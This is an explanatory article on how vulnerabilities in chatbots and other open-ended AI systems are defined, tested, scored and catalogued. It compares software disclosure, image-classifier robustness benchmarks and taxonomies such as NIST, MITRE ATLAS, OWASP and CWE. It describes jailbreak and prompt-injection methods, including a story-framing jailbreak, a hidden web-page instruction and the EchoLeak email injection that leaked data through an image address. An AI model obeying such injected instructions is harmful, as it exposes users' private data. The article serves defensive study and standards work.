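# Technical standards for identifying vulnerabilities in open-ended AI systems

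## What counts as a vulnerability, and what a standard for finding one does

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm. Technical standards for identifying vulnerabilities are shared rules for finding these weaknesses, measuring them, rating their severity and reporting them to whoever can fix them. Software engineers have developed such rules since the 1990s. The equivalent rules for AI systems such as chatbots, which accept almost any input and reply in free-form text, are new and incomplete. This is partly because people in the field still disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in these systems.

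Most proposals for AI borrow from the software practice, so it helps to see that practice working on a real bug.

### A bug in ordinary software

On 29 November 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a bug in React, a popular website-building toolkit created by Meta, through Meta's private bug-reporting programme. React turns certain requests from a visitor's browser into function calls on the website's server. Davidson had found that a specially built request could make the server run an attacker's code, with no login needed. According to React (2025), in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, Meta's security researchers confirmed the bug the next day, and by 1 December there was a fix, which the React team then checked with hosting companies and other affected projects. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the bug, listing the vulnerable versions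 (19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0) and the repaired ones. The team held back further technical detail until the fix had reached users.

One of the bug's two labels is CVE-2025-55182, an identifier from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Organisations authorised to assign these identifiers, often the software's own makers, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Under those rules, a record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the problem, and should also list the versions that contain a fix. The usual vocabulary for the cause is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake rather than individual bugs.

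The other label is 10.0, the maximum score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that CVSS measures severity, not risk. For example, a bug in a program nobody runs can score 10.0 even though it endangers no one.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a bug to those who can repair it and keeps quiet while they work (the embargo), and everyone publishes afterwards. The CVE Program does not impose a single disclosure policy on its members, though an embargo and a jointly chosen publication date are common. The process does not always run smoothly. NIST, the US standards agency, keeps a national database that used to add severity scores and product lists to every CVE record. It ended that full coverage in April 2026, when NIST (2026) reported that submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025.

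The React case went quickly because there was no dispute about what React was supposed to do. No reasonable specification lets a stranger run code on the server, and the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers breaches of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so the rule didn't have to be written down. The failure was also reproducible, so Meta could confirm it in a day. In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program asked AI companies that look for bugs in other people's software to provide reproducible evidence, validation by a human and, where feasible, a proposed fix.

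Cataloguers also use the fix to count vulnerabilities. Under the CVE rules, two problems normally get separate identifiers if a developer could repair one without repairing the other.

The software process requires a patch to remove a particular failure from particular versions of a product, not to make the product safe in general. Eight days after the React announcement, researchers who had been trying to break the patches found two more vulnerabilities, and users who had just updated had to update again. But *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) confirmed that the original vulnerability remained fixed.

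### From spam filters to chatbots

Even the simplest machine learning products don't fully fit these assumptions. A spam filter is a fixed classifier, a model that gives each input one label from a closed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Everyone expects it to make mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a report of one misfiled email is nearly useless to the vendor, and that even thousands of them may call for nothing more than new training data. The vendor needs to hear about an easy, repeatable way of getting past the filter. A single reproducible failure is therefore no longer enough to establish a vulnerability. Still, each email has a right label, at least in principle, so a tester with a large set of labelled emails can measure how often the filter is wrong.

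Now take a shop's customer-service assistant built on a language model. Customers can ask it about refunds, paste in a poem, or describe a rash and ask what to do. It is an open-ended system: free-form input, free-form output, and in some products actions as well, such as issuing the refund. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an entry for "open-ended domains", in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. (Some researchers also use "open-ended" for systems that keep producing novelty without end, which is a different sense.)

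An open-ended AI system has no complete specification, because nobody can write down the correct reply to every message. Whether a given paragraph about household chemicals counts as a failure depends on the shop's policy, who asked, and what the paragraph would let that person do.

Flaws in language models are also hard to reproduce. The models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same message can be refused once and answered the next time. Cattell and colleagues add that people using a model through a company's interface often cannot see which version they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once the company has changed something. Testers can instead report how often a problem occurs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared test of eight language models, in which 11.08% of replies were unsafe when testers made harmful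 requests plainly and 18.65% were unsafe when they disguised the same requests with known tricks. These rates are evidence of a weakness, but nobody could identify a line of code as the bug.

To patch a vulnerability, a developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its intended use. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Their example is that small, deliberate changes to a picture can still fool image classifiers after more than a decade of research.

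This last difference is easy to overstate. Sinha and colleagues observe that ordinary computing also has problems that cannot be patched. Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers cope by patching the specific exploits they know about, making attacks harder and layering several defences. Sinha and colleagues would handle AI the same way, treating a weakness that cannot be fixed as a class and each concrete instance of it as a separate vulnerability, which seems workable. The missing specification looks like the more serious problem, because without one, testers cannot agree that there is anything to reproduce or patch.

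### Flaws, hazards and the rest of the vocabulary

The broadest term in use is *flaw*, which has two competing definitions. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition depends heavily on the developer's own documentation, and a general-purpose chatbot has such a wide scope that little falls clearly outside it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This suits open-ended systems better, because a policy can be implied even where the developer didn't think to write one.

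An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. Longpre and colleagues give *hazard* and *vulnerability* the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, while security professionals use the second because they usually have an adversary in mind, which safety engineers need not. Maple and colleagues instead use hazard to mean a category of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, so the word's meaning depends on the paper.

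The adversary is the useful dividing line. Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes tells customers to mix two cleaning products that should never meet. That is a flaw and a hazard, and nobody has to attack anything for it to hurt someone. If a stranger can get the assistant to reveal another customer's address, that is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. Once an address actually leaks, there has been an incident. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that sorts cases in much this way, by asking whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. (A further question diverts anything involving child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence.)

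Four more terms come up often, and a school's homework helper can illustrate them. The school wants the helper to give hints but never the answers to the weekly quiz.

- A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. The helper's training to refuse requests for answers is one, and so is a separate filter that checks each reply before the pupil sees it.
- A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A pupil asks for a bedtime story in which a wise owl recites the quiz answers, and the helper obliges.
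- *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the system reads. A pupil asks for a summary of a web page whose author has buried a line telling any AI to praise the author's cat, and the summary ends with a compliment to the cat.
- *Red teaming* is structured testing in which people or programs play the adversary. Three teachers spend an afternoon trying to get the answers out of the helper and write down everything they tried.

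The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection, which makes prompt injection more like the attacks that security teams already handle. The term "red teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity it means imitating a realistic attacker against a whole working system, while AI developers often use it to mean searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The two groups hardly overlap in practice. Sinha and colleagues compared 69 papers on cybersecurity red teams with 99 on AI red teams, and none of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component.

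### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The software catalogues include prompt injection. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows the CWE entry for the underlying mistake, along with CVE-2024-3303, a case in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. In that case, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The CVE record lists affected and fixed versions, like the React one.

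Vulnerability disclosure policies mostly don't cover jailbreaks. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers (2025) covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data. It excludes jailbreaks, made-up facts and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a survey of what companies accept in vulnerability reports, found an acceptance rate of 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking. It also found that 36% of AI vendors offered no reporting channel.

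There is a reasonable case for not counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Engineers at NVIDIA argue that a model's statistical tendencies, including its susceptibility to adversarial inputs, are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition. They compare the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query. The database works as designed, they say, and the fault lies with the application that let the query through. The CVE Program's working group on AI leans towards the same view, emphasising in the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

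This fits the GitLab case well, because an application failed to protect a private discussion. It fits the homework helper badly, because the harm is the text itself and there is no database behind the model to secure. The application's owner could add a filter, but under the CVE rules a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally does not count as a vulnerability either, and language filters are very imperfect. The rules forbid deciding a case solely because the technology is AI, and they can be revised if a consensus forms on "vulnerability-like" issues. For now, CVE counts are almost useless for judging how easily people can jailbreak a chatbot.

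### Kinds of standard

The term "standard" covers several kinds of rules and guidance, some more binding than others. A formal standard is a text agreed by expert committees at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Maple and colleagues mention contributing to one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on responsible disclosure. Government guidance, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, recommends practices that most companies are free to ignore. Industry specifications, such as CVSS and the CVE rules, are sets of rules that practitioners maintain for themselves. The CVE Program is voluntary, but its board can revoke a member's right to assign identifiers if the member keeps breaking the rules. Legal duties are mandatory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

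There is also the shared benchmark, a common set of test inputs and scoring rules that lets people compare systems. It would be a minor item in ordinary security, but it matters more for open-ended systems because the scoring rules have to stand in for the missing specification. Maple and colleagues judged every reply against an assessment standard that MLCommons, an industry group, maintains for general safety testing. They criticise earlier jailbreak benchmarks for using their own ad hoc definitions of harm.

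A benchmark is still an odd standard, because it compares systems and does not report a particular defect that someone could fix. Maple and colleagues keep the exact prompts secret, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because developers could train their models to pass a published test. Outsiders can read the rules, but they cannot rerun the test unless MLCommons authorises them as auditors or researchers.

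Any standard for identifying vulnerabilities has to settle questions that React's engineers never needed to ask. For example, two consultants could test the homework helper and reach different conclusions that are both true. One might send forty polite requests for answers, get one answer, and report a failure rate of 2.5%. The other might spend a week refining a single story about an owl and report that the helper is highly vulnerable.

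To make findings comparable, a standard must specify what to look for. Some jailbreak benchmarks test only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, while others include hate speech and self-harm, so results from one do not carry over to another. The standard must also specify who the imagined attacker is and how much time, skill and access that person has. It must establish who or what judges a reply, and whether the owl story counts as one success or as one success in three hundred tries. Finally, it must specify how to rate the result, since a leaked quiz answer and a leaked home address both violate policy but differ in severity.

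A standard also has to specify whom to tell. Davidson had one obvious place to send the React report, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on its competitors' models too. Longpre and colleagues found that companies receiving such reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever discovers the flaw has to find and notify each affected developer separately.

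## Why tests for fixed classifiers do not carry over

Researchers who test fixed image classifiers have agreed on what to look for, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Their tests are probably the closest thing machine learning has to a standard way of finding vulnerabilities. People who test chatbots have borrowed much of the vocabulary, but the methods transfer badly.

### Adversarial examples

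In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures that a neural network had labelled correctly. A person could hardly see the changes, but the network labelled the altered pictures wrongly. In one set of examples, it labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, x, giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. An adversarial example is an altered picture, x + δ, that the classifier mislabels, where the size of the change, ‖δ‖, is at most a fixed limit, ε. Researchers mostly measure this size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between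 the original and altered pictures, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small changes matter mainly because neural networks behave much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier scores a picture made up of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), using weights of +0.01 and −0.01. If each number changes by 8/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and the score moves by about 0.02. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by about 0.96. The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits are consistent with this explanation. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half the labels correct, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correct.

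The limit ε makes all this measurable. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the tester knows the right label for every permitted change and a computer can count the successes. The limit also lets the defender make a definite claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

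Testers also have an efficient way to search for failures. Random testing is unlikely to find rare ones. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. But anyone who has a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each number in the picture to increase the error fastest. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes a step in that direction, brings the picture back within ε if it has gone too far, and repeats.

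### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so testers run attacks and report the share of pictures still labeled correctly. A successful attack proves a weakness, but the reported share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

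Researchers have repeatedly mistaken resistance to the usual attacks for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that the usual attacks follow. This stopped those attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs to beat the specific defence under test.

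Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built an automatic minimum test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that survived the previous ones:

- two versions of projected gradient descent, which shorten their own steps when progress stalls and use different measures of error
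- an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces another label
- an attack that uses no gradient and simply queries the model, up to 5,000 times per picture.

The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail even when a classifier is not robust. Croce and Hein describe a classifier whose scores were so extreme that its gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any labels. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 classifiers, it was more than ten percentage points lower.

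*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a public leaderboard. Its main table uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Classifiers must have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while labelling a picture, because no standard attack reliably tests classifiers that break these rules. Croce and colleagues also publish a lower score for a classifier when someone finds a better attack on it.

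According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the RobustBench table lists 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024. An ordinary undefended classifier has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% robust accuracy. An early model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained on adversarial versions of the pictures instead of the originals, has 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leading model has 73.71%. Progress has been slow, but these scores make it easy to measure. The second-place model would have ranked first on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

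### A certificate

For some classifiers, testers can go further and prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, lets the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation) and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

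R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. For scale, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a single pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The proof assumes the worst possible classifier. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of copies with the winning label can fall. The share falls most if the classifier's mistakes all lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It then drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 would reduce it from 99% to about 63%. The label still wins while the share is above one half, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof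 does not depend on how the network works inside.

Certifying a picture takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They accepted a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. They could certify correct labels for 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. The guarantee covers only small ℓ2 changes, but within that limit it rules out every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

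### Changing one element at a time

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the move from classifiers to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Replacing the parts of the image test one by one shows how.

| What changes | Search for failures | Proof | Repeating the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replaces pixels | No gradient over words themselves | Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words | Little effect |
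| No agreed "small change" | Any message is a possible attack | No obvious radius to certify | Testers may search different sets |
| Success needs judgement | No exact score to maximise | A proof would cover the judge's verdicts, not harm | Results vary with the judge |
| Random sampling | One try per prompt is not enough | Still possible: smoothing allows random classifiers | Two runs can differ |
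| Many-turn conversations | Each message depends on earlier replies | Harm may be spread over several replies | Conversations diverge |
| Tools and outside data | Attacks can arrive in a web page or file | A proof must cover content that other people write | Testers need the same tools and data |
| Frequent updates | Known attacks may stop working | A proof for one version says nothing about the next | The tested version may no longer exist |

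Language models are hard to test mainly because text can't be changed gradually, not because there are so many possible inputs. The models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing lies halfway between "owl" and "quiz", so swapping one token for another is a jump whose effect the gradient predicts poorly. Brightness in a picture varies smoothly, so testers can use the gradient to choose which changes to make, even when there are far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Within 8/255 of a single CIFAR-10 picture, there can be 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures.

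Rando and colleagues say that automatic search over text is therefore close to random search, and that the best attacks often come from human experts. With images, the best attacks came from automatic search. This difference matters for a standard because AutoAttack's main virtue is that two testers who run it on the same model get nearly the same result, and two human experts may not agree that closely.

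The loss of ε is more serious, because distance in words is a poor guide to whether the correct response should change. If a pupil writes to the homework helper, "Don't tell me the answer to question 3," deleting one word reverses the request. The bedtime story about the owl shares hardly any words with a plain request for the answers, but it is a request for the same thing. Rando and colleagues add that a jailbreak tester has less reason to want a limit. Classifier tests need one because a large enough change, such as turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, also changes the correct label. A chatbot's developer wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input. An attacker with a copy of the chatbot's model may even retrain it, which would be pointless with a classifier because anyone can train one to be wrong.

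With no limit, people also disagree about which attacks are worth counting. If a user pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Most testers would want to exclude this case, but Rando and colleagues point out that no universal rule does so.

When a system replies in free-form text, someone has to judge whether an attack worked. Early testers searched replies for set phrases. Many now use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues report that such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers can also fool these judges. Human judges struggle too, since non-experts can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Testing a defence also requires judgement, because a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless, and no single accuracy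 figure measures how useful a chatbot is.

Smoothing depends on a closed list of labels. Its vote works because 99,000 noisy copies of a picture can all get the label "cat". A chatbot's replies to 100,000 variants of a prompt may all be worded differently, so the tester would first have to sort them into categories such as "gives the quiz answer" and "doesn't", and the proof would then be about how the replies are sorted. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences while the goal is undefined and the attacks are unlimited.

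Random sampling does not by itself rule out proof, since the theorem of Cohen and colleagues also holds for randomised classifiers. But it does break the standard protocol. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised models partly because the label can differ between runs, so robust accuracy would need a new definition. This rule would exclude a chatbot at its normal settings. A tester also has to choose how many times to send each prompt, which affects the result considerably.

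Conversational systems have no fixed test set, because an attacker can steer the system gradually and choose each message based on the last reply. Two testers who start with the same plan will soon send different messages. An attacker can also split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Each reply is then acceptable on its own, so a test that scores replies one at a time does not detect the attack.

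When an assistant can use tools, a tester can often measure exactly whether a prompt injection succeeded. For example, the assistant either sent an email or didn't. No measure available for jailbreaks is as good. But the tester also needs a realistic set of tools, accounts and web pages for the assistant to use. Rando and colleagues say that the effort of adding new tasks and a reliance on simulation limit the most rigorous test environments, and that researchers often cannot see the system's intermediate steps.

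Updates mainly make tests harder to repeat. RobustBench offers more than 80 of its models for download, so a sceptic can attack the same network that the original tester attacked. Outsiders can't do this with a chatbot that its company may have changed since the first test. The product also usually includes filters and other components that they can't examine separately. If an attack stops working, an outsider can't tell whether the company has repaired the weakness or just blocked that attack.

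Rando and colleagues support their argument with six case studies, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. One objection they consider is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying every picture correctly, because the developer only has to prevent certain outputs. They answer that a model can output the same knowledge in many forms, including in pieces. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but see barely any improvement in the worst case, where a determined attacker keeps trying.

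The point about definitions seems right, and the others largely follow from it. The pessimism about progress is harder to assess, because if evaluations are as unreliable as Rando and colleagues say, a lack of progress is also difficult to establish. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding pick narrow, formal problems, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, and that those who want to expose real dangers state that aim.

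### Did the image tests describe real attackers?

The image tests are somewhat weaker than the comparison so far suggests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Researchers often justified their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could just knock the sign over.

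Real attackers usually have other constraints. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the video visibly, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A spammer can write any message that advertises the product. If a classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong, an attacker can also submit those without changing anything. Many defences against small changes made these ordinary errors more common.

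Gilmer and colleagues tried this kind of attack on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its ε limit. They changed only the background, by any amount, so that each digit stayed readable. Robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a random line across the digit, and it took a median of six tries to make the classifier err.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite complaint, that the test is too harsh, since changes at the standard budget of 8/255 are large enough for simple detectors to spot nearly all of them. Both complaints could be fair, because the budget does not describe any particular attacker.

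Carlini and colleagues defend the small-change model as a useful exercise. They accept that resisting small changes does not imply resisting realistic attacks, but say that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This is a good reason to use the test to reject defences, but it gives much less support for using it to certify a product as secure.

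Researchers had also tried to remove the limit before chatbots made the question urgent. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a classifier has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture, whether or not it resembles an existing one, and win if the classifier confidently contradicts the unanimous judgement of a panel of people. The classifier may abstain when unsure but must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. One confident mistake breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days wins the main prize.

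Even with only two labels, then, removing the limit brings back the need for human judges and an endless set of inputs. To that extent, classifiers and chatbots differ in degree. Someone writing a jailbreak, much like a spammer, can write anything that carries the payload. Chatbot testers are working on a real problem, but they lack the precise measure of progress that image researchers had for a problem few real attackers posed.

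### The parts that are still classifiers

An open-ended product usually contains some fixed classifiers. A filter on the homework helper's input labels each message "allow" or "block", and a filter on its output does the same for replies. A permission check that decides whether an assistant may send an email and a judge that marks replies "harmful" or "harmless" are also classifiers.

A tester can examine these parts separately, which restores several conveniences of testing a fixed classifier. The filter has a closed list of labels, it can give the same answer every time, and its owner can keep an old version for retesting. As with a spam filter, the owner can count its mistakes on labelled messages, both the harmless messages it blocks and the requests for answers it misses. But the tester still can't limit the test to small changes to an input, because the messages are text and a pupil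 may write anything.

The rules of Brown and colleagues suit this situation well. An attacker could send the homework helper any message that a panel of teachers unanimously recognises as a request for quiz answers, and would win if the filter confidently allowed it. The filter could pass doubtful messages to a teacher, as long as it handled at least 80% of ordinary messages by itself. Every recorded failure would be undisputed, but the test would provide little information about borderline cases, because requiring unanimity would exclude many of them.

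Gilmer and colleagues offer two further ideas that transfer easily. The first is to start from what attackers already do. They praise earlier researchers who noticed that spammers were misspelling telltale words and built a spam filter to resist that trick. The second is to check the test itself by comparing attackers who know different amounts about the system. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less, since the extra knowledge can be ignored. If experts with full access to a filter beat it less often than outsiders did, the experts' attack was probably incomplete.

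Good results for a filter can still mislead. Rando and colleagues warn that if the filter resembles the judge, it will block the same replies that the judge would have marked as harmful. The system then gets a nearly perfect score even if both miss the same attacks. A filter can also be right about every message while the product fails. A pupil trying to get the answer to a multiple-choice question can ask the helper what is wrong with option A, then B, then D. Each message is a reasonable request for a hint, so the filter correctly allows all three, but together the replies reveal that the answer is C.

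## How weaknesses are named and catalogued

The pupil who gets the quiz answer by elimination has found a real weakness in the homework helper, but it has no obvious name. Names matter because several people have to deal with the same finding. With a shared list of weakness types, testers can show which types they tried and which they skipped. A company can see whether two outside reports describe the same problem, and can send each report to the team that trains the model, builds the product around it or runs the filters, as appropriate.

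Several organisations keep lists of weaknesses, and each groups them differently. Looking up the same flaw in every list is the easiest way to see the differences.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material and follows the instructions. It puts some of that material into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sends it to the attacker when it tries to load the image. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

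### Four ways to divide the subject

NIST's taxonomy comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative systems they list four goals:

- stopping other people from using the system
- making it work against its intended purpose
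- getting at private information
- getting round the owner's restrictions on use, which they call misuse enablement.

An attacker may be able to control the training data or the model, send the model queries, or control resources it reads, such as web pages and documents.

In EchoLeak, an attacker who controls one resource, an email, seeks private information from a generative system already in use. In NIST's terms, the method is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and the result is "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039). Vassilev and colleagues give a very similar example of the latter, in which an assistant in an email program forwards messages to an attacker. However, they mention leaks through images under a neighbouring entry, "leaking information from user interactions" (NISTAML.036), so two careful analysts could choose different labels from the same taxonomy.

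MITRE, the US non-profit that also runs the CWE list, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that many security teams already use. ATLAS separates tactics, the attacker's goal at each step, from techniques, the ways of achieving it. EchoLeak can therefore be described as a sequence of entries in which the attacker uses indirect prompt injection to take over the assistant, then a technique from the exfiltration tactic to get the data out. Describing an attack in steps helps defenders, who can stop it at any of them.

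ATLAS also records how much evidence there is for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those that have worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, and scripted attacks that defenders can run against their own systems. The initial scripts included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so testers can turn at least some entries into tests fairly directly.

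OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes short lists of the main risks to applications. Its 2025 list for language model applications has ten entries, starting with prompt injection. EchoLeak fits that entry, but it also fits "sensitive information disclosure", because confidential data leaked, and "improper output handling", because the product let a generated reply load an external image. OWASP's separate top ten for agents, published in December 2025, starts with "agent goal hijack", which also fits EchoLeak if Copilot counts as an agent. These lists are easy to use in a design meeting, but their categories overlap heavily.

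The CWE list classifies developers' mistakes. It has an entry for input used in prompts, CWE-1427, and one for checking generated output, CWE-1426, which was added in version 4.15, according to PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework*. It is unclear whether CWE-1427 covers EchoLeak. The copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, lists applications that don't separate trusted from untrusted input as a source of the weakness, which describes EchoLeak well. But it also includes a note that a different CWE might be needed for prompts built from untrusted third-party sources, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", or for jailbreaking.

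CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, the older entry for command injection, and Microsoft's CVE record describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection". Some AI flaws need no new entry. Cisco, which takes part in the CWE working group on AI, reports that the group added AI-related examples to older entries such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. A program that runs whatever query a model writes has the same flaw, with the model as the source of untrusted text.

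| List | What it sorts | Possible labels for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Attacks, by goal, access and stage | Indirect prompt injection; privacy compromise; compromising connected resources |
| MITRE ATLAS | Steps in an attack | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration |
| OWASP, language-model applications | Risks to an application | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; improper output handling |
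| OWASP, agents | Risks to an agent | Agent goal hijack |
| CWE | Developers' mistakes | CWE-1427, CWE-1426 or the older CWE-77 |

### Where the labels conflict

The lists broadly agree that an outsider's text reached the model, the model treated it as instructions, and private data left the company. Their labels differ mostly because some name the cause, some the route and some the consequence. This matters only when someone counts incidents. Suppose three companies each suffer an attack like EchoLeak, and one files it under prompt injection, one under information disclosure and one under output handling. A summary by OWASP category would show three different problems, each occurring once. Recording cause, route and consequence in separate fields would prevent this, and NIST's taxonomy comes closest to doing so.

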